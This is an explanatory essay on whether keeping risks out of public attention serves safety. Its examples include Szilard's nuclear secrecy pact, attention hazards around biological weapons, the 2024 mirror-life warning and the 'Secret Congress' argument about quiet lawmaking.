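# Keeping risks out of public attention: whether it serves safety and how long it lasts

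## What is a low-salience strategy?

A low-salience strategy is a deliberate effort to keep a risk, or a response to it, from getting wide public attention. Many such efforts serve private interests, as when a company keeps quiet about a faulty product. But physicists, food-safety officials and climate policymakers have also at times chosen quiet for the sake of safety, judging that they could manage a danger better if fewer people were thinking about it. People worried about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) spent years arguing over whether to do the same. Publicity can give bad actors ideas, cause alarm out of proportion to the hazard, or turn a technical negotiation into a partisan fight, but sometimes it is the only thing that moves a government to act.

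### Salience and its measurement

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Wlezien (2003) recounts in *On the Salience of Political Issues* that scholars of voting first used the word for the importance that individual voters attach to issues when they judge candidates. In the standard measure, pollsters ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, and researchers treat the share who answer "the environment", for example, as the salience of that issue.

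Wlezien's objection is that the answers mix two quantities: how important an issue is, and how badly things are going. A standard model of voting separates them. Suppose that voter i holds position Sᵢⱼ on issue j and that a politician holds position Qⱼ. The voter's satisfaction with the politician, Uᵢ, is then

Uᵢ = a₀ + B Σⱼ bᵢⱼ |Sᵢⱼ − Qⱼ|ˣ + uᵢ

Here B is negative, so distance lowers satisfaction; a₀ is a constant; the exponent x lets large gaps count disproportionately more than small ones; and uᵢ stands for everything else. The weights bᵢⱼ, which add up to 1 for each voter, measure how important each issue is to that voter. The gap |Sᵢⱼ − Qⱼ| measures the problem, meaning how far the voter is from getting what he or she wants. (Q can also stand for actual conditions, such as the state of the economy.) An "important problem" is the product of weight and gap, and in theory the respondent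 names the issue with the largest product.

An issue can climb in the polls because people care more about it, because conditions have worsened, or because another problem has gone away. Worsening conditions explain a meaningful part of this movement. In American data for 1973 to 2000, Wlezien found that more people named an economic problem when the leading economic indicators weakened, and more named foreign affairs when dislike of Russia rose. Rewording the question does little to separate these causes. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared answers about the most important "issue" with answers about the most important "problem", found them strikingly similar, and concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive".

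This weakness makes the measure less useful for studying dangers that lie mostly in the future. When a technology has not yet hurt anyone, the gap between what people want and what they have is small, so few respondents will name it, even if many would call it important if asked about it directly. A low number is therefore weak evidence that anyone has suppressed the issue or that the public would not care about it.

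Low salience differs from secrecy, which means withholding facts. A matter can be public knowledge and still have low salience. Every British adult could have known about Britain's membership of the European Union, yet in a YouGov survey of March 2014, cited in *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021), only 13% put Europe among their top three concerns for the next general election. The Conservatives won that election in 2015 on a manifesto that promised a referendum, and Brexit became the defining issue of British politics without anyone leaking anything. A leak can end a secret but cannot hurt an arrangement that rests only on indifference, which a campaign can end by giving people a reason to care.

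### Four strategies

Low-salience strategies differ in what their users want to keep quiet, and from whom.

Some people withhold the idea of a weapon or technology from those who might build it. They worry about an attention hazard, the danger that drawing attention to a threat gives someone the idea of pursuing it. A public warning also reaches would-be builders, and it may help them even if it contains no technical details, because they learn from it that serious people think the weapon or technology is feasible.

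Officials may also play down a risk when speaking to the general public. They usually argue that alarm would do more damage than the hazard, because people might flee, hoard supplies, refuse a useful medicine or stop buying safe food. This argument depends on a forecast of how the public will behave, which may be wrong.

Negotiators may want to keep talks over rules away from voters and the press so that they can trade concessions and work through technical detail without having to defend each move in public. Morgan and Ibsen describe how, during the Brexit talks, the EU, several Conservative politicians and business organisations all argued that the withdrawal treaty needed detailed work that was impossible under constant publicity. According to Democracy Uprising's *Climate of Change*, which retells a 2012 report in the *Guardian*, Barack Obama's White House held an off-the-record meeting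 with environmental leaders in the spring of 2009, when it was backing climate legislation and regulation, and asked them to avoid the words "climate change". Its focus groups and polls had suggested that the phrase was not a winning message, and it feared attacks from industry and conservative groups. It wanted to keep quiet about the reason for the rules more than the rules themselves. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper uses the term "quiet politics" for policymaking on issues that voters ignore, where, in his account, organised business has the most influence.

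The remaining strategy is to treat a policy response as unserious. People who use it may discuss the risk as openly as they like. They aim to keep one proposed remedy outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose at a given time without being dismissed out of hand, so the audience that matters is ministers, editors, funders and experts. One safety reason for this strategy is moral hazard, here the worry that having a fallback response weakens the will to prevent the harm. Another is that a proposal that sounds extreme may discredit related but more modest measures.

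The number of people whose attention matters varies greatly across these cases. Withholding an idea may require that a few dozen specialists stay quiet and that a few potential builders don't learn of it, while playing down a risk means managing what millions of people believe. Officials can also combine strategies, for instance by reassuring the public while they negotiate new rules in private. If one strategy is exposed, the other tends to be exposed too.

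### How issues gain and lose attention

Most problems are quiet most of the time, without any help. The economist Anthony Downs gave the classic account of why. In Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, the argument is that American attention rarely stays on one domestic issue for long, even when the problem is continuing and crucial. A problem leaps into prominence, stays there briefly and fades, still largely unresolved. Downs called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

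- a pre-problem stage, in which the condition exists and may already alarm experts, but the public has not noticed;
- alarmed discovery, together with euphoric enthusiasm about solving the problem;
- a growing realisation of what significant progress would cost;
- a gradual decline of public interest;
- a post-problem stage, in which attention has moved elsewhere.

Anyone pursuing a low-salience strategy can try to prolong the cycle's pre-problem stage and, if that fails, wait for the public to lose interest. By then, however, even a short burst of attention may have created agencies and programmes that outlast it. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's idea across areas of American policy and found that organisational activity in government peaks either at the height of public concern or just after it. Critics of Downs have added that new institutions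 can sustain attention, and that attention to one issue can raise or suppress attention to another.

An issue often becomes prominent after a focusing event, such as a sudden accident, disclosure or crisis. John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied how American officials choose what to work on, observed that a problem often needs a push to get their attention, which may be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. In 1997 Thomas Birkland defined a potential focusing event more narrowly, as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or points to greater harm to come, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at virtually the same time. The last element is a problem for anyone trying to keep an issue quiet, because officials lose the chance to decide when and how people find out.

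Focusing events can take years to have an effect. After Swissair, the Swiss national airline, collapsed in 2001, it emerged that managers were highly paid even in cases of obvious failure. In 2006, campaigners launched a popular initiative against "fat-cat salaries", which required 100,000 signatures. Business opposed it, but Morgan and Ibsen report that 67.9% of voters accepted it in March 2013. Twelve years is a long time for an issue to last under Downs's scheme. The Swiss initiative system probably helped a lot, because it lets a small group of committed people force a national vote. The meaning of an event is also open to interpretation. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a recent article, describes how policy entrepreneurs, people who put effort into promoting a particular policy, use narratives to explain what an event means and what would prevent the next one.

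Other people work to stop an issue from rising at all. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described this in a 1962 essay on the "two faces" of power. Political scientists had been studying power by looking at who won open disputes. Bachrach and Baratz argued that people also exercise power earlier, by confining politics to safe issues so that the dispute never takes place. They later called this "nondecision-making", and said that people achieve it by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths and political procedures. It is both effective and hard to study because the issue never comes to a vote.

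Roger Cobb and Marc Howard Ross named the tactics "agenda denial" in 1997. They described it, as quoted in the abstract of Cherry (2007), as the process by which issues that one would expect to receive meaningful consideration "fail to get taken seriously". They arranged the tactics roughly by how much each demands of the user. Ignoring a problem, or calling it an isolated incident, demands little. Attacking the people who raise it, or placating them with a committee that has no power, demands more, and threats or legal action demand more still. Cherry's paper, *Analyzing the Network Neutrality Debate Through Awareness of Agenda Denial*, applied the scheme to the American dispute over whether internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and interpreted the opponents' framing of the issue as agenda denial. Cherry hoped that policymakers who know the tactics could better tell sound objections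 from rhetoric. Making that distinction is a difficulty for the whole concept, since some proposals fail to get taken seriously because they are bad, and a critic who says so in good faith is not practicing agenda denial.

Ridicule is one of the easier tactics to use because it needs no counter-argument. Marx Ferree (2004), in *Soft Repression*, groups it with stigma and silencing as the means that non-state actors typically use against challengers in place of violence, with examples from women's movements. Ridicule targets the individual who speaks, so a scientist or official who expects colleagues to laugh may never voice a proposal. The two sides in Marx Ferree's cases want opposite things, whereas people who use ridicule as a safety strategy may share the target's goal and disagree only about which remedies will help.

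Two other methods don't involve attacking anyone. One is to present the issue as technical. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who study long periods of policy stability and the sudden changes that interrupt them, argue that a dull, technical image lets a small circle of specialists keep an issue in a single venue, while a dramatic image draws in other institutions. Morgan and Ibsen agree that the more technical an issue gets, the less likely it is to become noisy, though they also cite a technical labour negotiation in Denmark that became noisy in 2012. The other method is to draw attention to a different issue. According to an account that Morgan and Ibsen summarise, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary fought noisy battles over culture and immigration while it quietly settled terms with foreign multinationals. This method relies on Wlezien's arithmetic, by which an issue can drop down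 the list although nothing about it has changed.

### Working, and lasting

A low-salience strategy works if it lowers the expected harm, that is, the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. The comparison is with what would have happened in the open, and the sum has to include the outcomes in which the quiet ends badly. Let H₁ be the expected harm if the quiet holds, H₂ the expected harm if it breaks down, H₀ the expected harm under open discussion, and q the probability of breakdown. The strategy works if

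(1 − q) H₁ + q H₂ < H₀

When H₁ is the smallest of the three and H₂ the largest, this condition is equivalent to q < (H₀ − H₁) / (H₂ − H₁). Suppose the harm is 10 if the risk is discussed openly (H₀), 8 if the quiet holds (H₁), and 20 if the quiet breaks down and the public loses trust (H₂). The strategy then reduces expected harm only if the chance of breakdown is below one in six. If a breakdown caused a harm of only 12, that threshold would rise to one in two.

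A strategy is stable if nobody who could end it would gain by doing so, and if it can survive a shock such as a leak or an accident. Both conditions are necessary because an arrangement that suits everyone inside it may still collapse at the first accident, and one that could survive an accident may include someone with a good reason to talk. Those who can end a quiet arrangement include insiders with documents, rivals who would profit from a scandal, and people who lose by the deal. In Denmark, union members voted down agreements their leaders had quietly reached with employers, after the media and internal opponents showed who would lose.

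A low-salience strategy is not good merely because it lasts. Keeping an issue out of public attention may protect a harmful practice for decades. When the strategy is useful, it may last only a few months, though that is sometimes long enough.

The historical record is a biased guide on both points because failures lead to inquiries, court cases and headlines, while successes often leave no record. If a government never builds a weapon because nobody there thought of it, no archive will contain the decision. Suppose that ten groups try to keep something quiet and five succeed, but all five failures and only one success become known. A historian will find six cases and conclude that the strategy fails five times in six, when it actually fails half the time. Even the 2009 White House meeting is on record because a newspaper broke the story three years later.

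Some errors make low-salience strategies look more successful than they are. Participants may credit their discretion for averting a danger that was never real, and silence may do damage that nobody traces back to it. On balance, the record probably still overstates how often these strategies fail, but by how much depends on the strategy. Quiet negotiations that succeed usually end in a treaty or a regulation, which anyone can read and date, so successes and failures are both visible to some degree. The evidence on withheld ideas is much worse. The best of it comes from cases where documents were released whether or not the strategy worked, as when a government opens its archives on a fixed schedule.

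## Can silence keep a dangerous technology from being built?

The best-documented attempt to withhold an idea began in January 1939, when physicists in New York learned that two chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. One of the physicists, the Hungarian refugee Leo Szilard, had realised in 1933 that if a nucleus released two neutrons whenever one struck it, those two could strike other nuclei and start a chain reaction that would release enormous amounts of energy. He had been looking for such a reaction for five years. If uranium behaved this way, someone could perhaps build a bomb, and Szilard did not want Germany to build one first. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what happened next, drawing on the participants' papers and later interviews.

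### The pact that failed

Szilard had already tried secrecy in Britain in the mid-1930s. He patented his idea for a nuclear chain reaction, persuaded the government to keep the patent secret, and proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic because they disliked secrecy, suspected he wanted money from the patent, and thought his chain reaction would not work. They were right about the last point, since none of the mechanisms he then had in mind could have sustained one. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have thought the idea workable. Szilard complained that many people would find it premature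 to act until it was too late. He had a point, but he was asking colleagues to give up open publication because of a danger they had good grounds to doubt.

By early 1939 the evidence was better, but Szilard still could not persuade Enrico Fermi to keep the research secret. Fermi, who had just arrived from Fascist Italy, was the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. In his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says that a colleague, Isidor Rabi, took the request to Fermi and reported his answer as "Nuts!" Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi did this by playing the possibility down, while he himself assumed the worst and took precautions. Fermi's approach might have avoided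 a false alarm, but it left every physicist free to publish.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose laboratory was one of the few that could find out whether fission released neutrons. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and said that some scientists in New York were considering whether to withhold results. They had not yet agreed on anything, and he said only that he might send a cable later. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his work on fission but not secrecy. To the French it looked as though Szilard was speaking for himself and Fermi would publish first if they waited. Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

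The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. At a meeting in Washington a few days later, Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, argued for holding the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority and arranged for the journal to delay. Then news of the French note arrived, and Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction would depend. He also thought that Joliot would have to agree to withhold his results, because otherwise the Americans could read them without sharing their own.

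While the head of the physics department, George Pegram, considered the matter, Szilard's circle tried to organise a pact. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled his friend Halban a proposal that would let scientists keep quiet without losing credit for their discoveries. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish the date, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. This plan won much more support than the one of 1935. Two prominent British physicists promised to back it, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute to wait.

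The French refused, partly because Joliot believed in the international fellowship of science and had little sympathy for secrecy. His team also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr would have carried more weight. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. And papers circulating in four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

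An error by an American news agency, Science Service, made things worse. In February it had reported that the Washington group had seen neutrons coming from uranium. These neutrons were a side effect that could not sustain a chain reaction, but in March the agency wrongly described the French discovery as confirming that work. Joliot's team cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, and after one more exchange Joliot decided to publish. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account, attributed the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* that had been sent in before all the Americans had joined. Weart's version is probably better, since he had the cables and the French team's recollections.

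Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish as well. According to Szilard, that decision rested partly on a mistake. Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that they were already public. But Szilard had told Goldhaber himself, under a pledge of secrecy. The pact's failure was an early case of the unilateralist's curse, in which the chance that someone acts grows with the number of people who can act alone. Only Paris and Columbia were doing this kind of experiment, Weart found, but one refusal was still enough to break the pact.

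### What publication set off

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and start experiments. Soviet physicists wrote to their Academy of Sciences at about this time, perhaps for the same reason.

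The French paper therefore helped to start the German project, but silence probably would not have prevented one. Fission had been discovered in Berlin, and once physicists knew of it, several asked whether it released neutrons. German physicists would probably have asked too. A pact might have delayed the project by some months.

The delay might also have affected countries other than Germany. Thomson later chaired the British committee that concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Wellerstein considers its report, the Maud Report, the real turning point in the American programme, more than the letter Albert Einstein signed for Szilard in 1939. By silencing Joliot, Szilard might have slowed the people he most wanted to hurry, unless the manuscripts passing privately between laboratories had alarmed the British just as much.

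### The censorship that held

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in the United States, which was still neutral, kept publishing. Szilard pressed the government's new uranium committee to do something about secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up the publications their careers depended on. The government would not act, and in April 1940 an admiral at one of the committee's rare meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they felt necessary.

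In February, Szilard had already sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a uranium and graphite reactor would work, and asked the editor to delay printing it to keep the work from Germany. He also used the threat of publication to put pressure on Washington. Through Einstein, he told the White House that the paper would appear unless somebody decided to withhold it, and he meant to hold it back only if the government took the research seriously. Another meeting of the uranium committee followed.

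Fermi next measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, which would determine whether it could be used in a reactor. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper. This time Pegram took Szilard's side, and Fermi complied. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element capable of fission, later named plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to hold it back. But in June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step towards that element. They had broken no promise, and they saw nothing to hide because they had not connected their result with fission.

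Protests from as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a more systematic arrangement. Breit, who sat on a division of the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. A subcommittee read the papers and advised on each, and authors could expect eventual publication with the original date. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April 1940 and Weart to about the beginning of June. On either date, it came well over a year before the United States entered the war, and no law required anyone to take part. When Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium in the winter of 1940–41, they submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*. The journal held back the details until after the war, according to a review in Inference of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*.

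Several things had changed since the spring of 1939. Szilard had needed every laboratory to agree, but Breit needed only a few editors, who handled almost every American paper. The French could no longer publish. Above all, German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but now felt the country was essentially on a war basis.

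The new secrecy caused problems within the American effort. Before the April meeting, the chairman of the uranium committee told Alexander Sachs, who had carried Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, that Szilard and Fermi should not attend because the matter was secret, even though they had produced the figures the committee was to discuss. They got in only after Sachs lost his temper. The secrecy also lasted much longer than its founders intended. Wellerstein traces its gradual development from self-censorship to censorship by journals, then to civilian government secrecy, and finally to the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb.

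### What Germany missed

By the spring of 1939 anyone could read in the journals that a chain reaction might be possible, so the later silence mostly concealed how to produce one. Weart lists the main unpublished findings of 1940: that graphite would work in a reactor, that reactors could make plutonium, and that a bomb was feasible with the rare form of uranium that undergoes fission most readily. German physicists concluded from their own measurements that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. In his boldest claim, Weart suggests that the course of the war might conceivably have been different if Columbia had published its figure for graphite.

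Later research makes this less likely. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) re-examined the German reports in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. The failure is usually blamed on Walther Bothe, who measured too high a value for graphite's absorption in January 1941. Park and colleagues found that the American values were also wrong, because both sides relied on the same faulty measurement from 1935. In December 1939, Werner Heisenberg, the leading German theorist, had already estimated carbon's absorption at the same figure that Fermi obtained in April 1940 and that Pegram made Fermi withhold. Within a few months of Bothe's experiment, another German physicist found impurities that could explain part of the result.

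The German army knew about those impurities when it reviewed the project in February 1942. It concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. The raw material was also in short supply because the steel industry needed it. With a long war ahead, the army wanted research that would produce results soon. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too, but then physicists visited a Pennsylvania company that had found an exceptionally pure source.

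If Park and colleagues are right, publishing Fermi's figure would have changed little. It might have led German physicists to doubt Bothe's result sooner, because a measurement is stronger evidence than a theoretical estimate. It would not have given them the material or persuaded the army to wait.

The case is stronger for the silence about how little uranium a bomb would need. Two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked this out in 1940 in a secret memorandum that led to the Maud Report. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, points out that the report reached both Washington and Moscow, while the Germans never did the equivalent work. Yet Peierls had earlier published a theoretical paper on the subject, after wondering whether he should, and two Soviet physicists used it to reach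 a similar conclusion on their own. German physicists could in principle have done the same. Holloway mentions other explanations for their failure, including a divided scientific community and Heisenberg's lack of eagerness. In 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Heisenberg what resources he would need, and Heisenberg named so small a sum that Speer decided the scientists were not serious.

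Szilard has since become a standard example of someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and acted in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published a report by Katja Grace to check whether this is true (*New report*, 2015). Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises Grace's verdict as limited or ambiguous success at best, though Szilard's campaign probably helped to bring about later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their work could lead to. That verdict seems about right. The silence of 1940 denied Germany some useful information, but it probably had little effect on the outcome because Germany had enough other reasons to fail.

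### Flerov and the missing papers

The censorship also alerted a Soviet physicist to the secret American project. Georgy Flerov, a young researcher who in 1940 had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, had failed to persuade colleagues or officials to resume Soviet nuclear research, which war work had halted. Then he looked through American journals and saw that papers on nuclear physics had stopped appearing. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start its own. Igor Golovin, who worked with the head of the Soviet project, gave a related account, in which the complete lack of American response to Flerov's own discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books quotes Golovin's account from a book by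 the American physicist Herbert York.

Flerov knew the field well enough to notice what was missing from the journals in a library, and he reached his conclusion without help from spies. Breit's committee had let harmless papers through, and even a few of them might have hidden the gap. But Smyth records that physicists almost completely stopped sending papers to the committee as they moved into war work. So even without censorship, Flerov would have seen many familiar names disappear from the journals.

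His letter probably mattered less than the legend suggests. A review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books says it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Soviet intelligence had obtained the Maud Report in October 1941, half a year before he wrote. Moscow did nothing with it at first. German armies were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that material this good might be a trap. After further intelligence about German work, Stalin signed an order in September 1942 to investigate whether a uranium bomb was possible. The Wilson Center, which publishes documents from Soviet archives, attributes the small programme that followed to both prodding by Stalin's scientists and reports from spies.

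The spies supplied far more than Flerov could infer from the missing papers. He could tell that a project existed, and perhaps that serious people thought a bomb feasible. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, learned from the Maud Report that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought, and spies later gave him the American design on which the first Soviet bomb was based. An enemy would find it harder to fake a gap in the literature than a stolen report, so the gap could have helped to settle doubts like Beria's, but there is no sign that anyone in Moscow used it that way.

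Even the stolen documents did not create much urgency. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the Soviet project was still mostly laboratory work in May 1945. Stalin made it a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, when the world knew the bomb worked. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people.

### Weapons that advertise themselves

Szilard was worried about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named an attention hazard. In his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, Bostrom pointed out that the hazard can exist even if the idea is already known. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, and defenders shorten that search when they concentrate openly on the threats that frighten them most. Bostrom added that clumsy suppression can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable, as Flerov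 did in 1942.

A government can create an attention hazard through its actions as well as its statements. In 1969 Richard Nixon ordered a review of the American biological weapons programme, which dated from the Second World War. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued that the programme harmed American security. He reasoned that a country with nuclear weapons had little need for biological ones, but its research could show poorer countries that biological weapons worked and were worth having. Countries that could never afford a nuclear programme might then get a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Officials also doubted that biological weapons had much military use. That November Nixon renounced them and limited American research to defence.

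Meselson argued that an American biological weapons programme advertised the weapons, but the remedy was public. Nixon announced that the United States would give them up unilaterally, which signalled that they were not worth having. His announcement helped to bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned them.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes with a civilian front, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected in 1989. Many Soviet officials believed that the American renunciation was a trick. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief by passing false reports of a continuing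 secret programme through double agents. Soviet scientists were also interested because advances in molecular biology, which Western laboratories published openly, seemed to make new kinds of weapon possible.

None of this refutes Meselson, whose argument was mainly about countries that had not yet taken an interest. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, so Soviet leaders did not need an American example to think of one. But it does show that ending the advertising can do little to stop a rival who is already convinced, particularly when the treaty has no inspections. Iraq and South Africa both started programmes after the renunciation. It is hard to say whether it discouraged other countries, because governments that hold back leave few records of doing so.

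The most direct evidence for an attention hazard comes from al-Qaeda. In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said came from the office of the group's military chief, Muhammad Atef. One contained a message to Atef, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, who had been reading about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that despite the weapons' extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to ..." by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point in 2009, suggest that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the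 population of Washington.

People who favour discretion about biological risks often quote this message, and it deserves some weight, because adversaries rarely explain in private where an idea came from. But it is a single document, in which one man gives his own account of his motives. George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the Aum Shinrikyo cult's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to Pita and Gunaratna, al-Qaeda had a committee for such weapons from the early 1990s. The warnings may therefore have steered an existing ambition towards germs without creating it.

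The programme that followed also started small, with an initial budget of between $2,000 and $4,000. The first scientist al-Zawahiri recruited reported that he could not obtain what he needed and complained about the lack of money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A successor was still at work when the American invasion shut down the laboratory in 2001. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, argues that the group's efforts were far more advanced than people remember and that only the invasion disrupted them. Harmouch runs a defence consultancy and is arguing for renewed vigilance, but an American commission also concluded in 2005 that the biological programme had been further along than intelligence agencies had thought. On either view, al-Zawahiri believed public statements by American officials that the weapons were easy to make, then found that this was wrong.

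### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists faced Szilard's problem and chose the opposite course. They published a warning in *Science*, and a technical report of about 300 pages, against creating "mirror life". Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same set. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of them, and the scientists feared that immune systems and natural predators would largely fail to recognise it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. They thought that making one was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances.

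Some of them, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells themselves. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that doing so would be safe, and that funders not support work towards creating them. They did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

The warning carries an attention hazard, but there were good reasons to accept it. The idea was already in the scientific literature, and the people most likely to build a mirror cell were well-meaning researchers who, like the Berkeley physicists of 1940, might not see the danger in the next step. A secret pact could not have reached all of them or the agencies that funded them. A malicious group that read the warning would still face years of research that no laboratory had yet managed. Szilard, by contrast,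 had only weeks, and he feared a hostile state with some of the world's best physicists.

The warning led to open meetings in 2025. Scientists discussed mirror life in February at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering fifty years earlier. They met again at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. Participants disagreed most sharply over where research should stop. Some also wanted to rule out key components, such as a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins, because building it would bring a whole mirror organism much closer. Chemists who hoped to use that machinery to make drugs thought this would give up real benefits to avoid a distant danger.

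## Is policy better when the public is not watching?

People who favour quiet lawmaking want few people to notice a bill while its supporters negotiate it, because they think attention gives politicians reasons to oppose rules they would otherwise accept. This aim is more modest than Szilard's aim of keeping an idea out of print, since anyone can read a law once it passes.

### Secret Congress

Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon made the best-known version of this argument in the newsletter Slow Boring in 2021. They argued that the US Congress passes a good deal of bipartisan legislation because the public is not paying attention, and called this side of the legislature "Secret Congress". Their examples include a rewrite of federal school policy, a five-year transport law worth $305 billion and tougher rules on shell companies. Another is an energy package passed in late 2020, which its supporters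 did not present as a climate bill. It included $35 billion for clean energy research and a cut in hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases.

The argument is that members of Congress want to be re-elected, and new laws give them something to take credit for. But a famous bipartisan success also helps the president, and votes in congressional elections now follow presidential approval closely, so a member of the other party who contributes to it hurts their own side. They may also attract a challenger in the next primary, because primary voters tell pollsters they would rather have someone who fights the other party than someone who helps their state. If few voters have heard of a bill, both drawbacks mostly disappear.

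Yglesias and Bazelon therefore advise reformers to keep the president out of it, avoid party labels, and work with a few interested members of Congress from each party. They concede that this is hard for advocacy groups, which need visible work to show their funders. The policy analyst Anton Leicht later applied similar reasoning to AI.

The causation may run the other way. A bill about water pipes may get little attention because hardly anyone disagrees with it. Some of the essay's examples also fit badly. The veterans' law on the list was not obscure, since it followed a national scandal over hospital waiting times. Two of the essay's cases of deadlock ended within about a year. In August 2021, 19 Republican senators voted for Joe Biden's heavily publicised infrastructure bill. In June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, 15 Republican senators voted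 for a modest gun law. Without the publicity, there would probably have been no gun bill.

### What a president's support does to a vote

Yglesias and Bazelon's best evidence comes from *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), in which the political scientist Frances Lee examined Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 to see whether the parties split more often over items on the president's agenda. Because presidents often champion contentious causes, Lee controlled for subject matter and analysed ideologically divisive issues separately. She still found the parties farther apart on the president's items.

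The effect is easiest to see on issues where the parties had no clear ideological positions. Mother Jones' *Polarization and Presidents* (2010), citing Lee's research, reported that 39% of these issues ended in party-line votes in the Senate, but the share rose to 56% if the president took a position.

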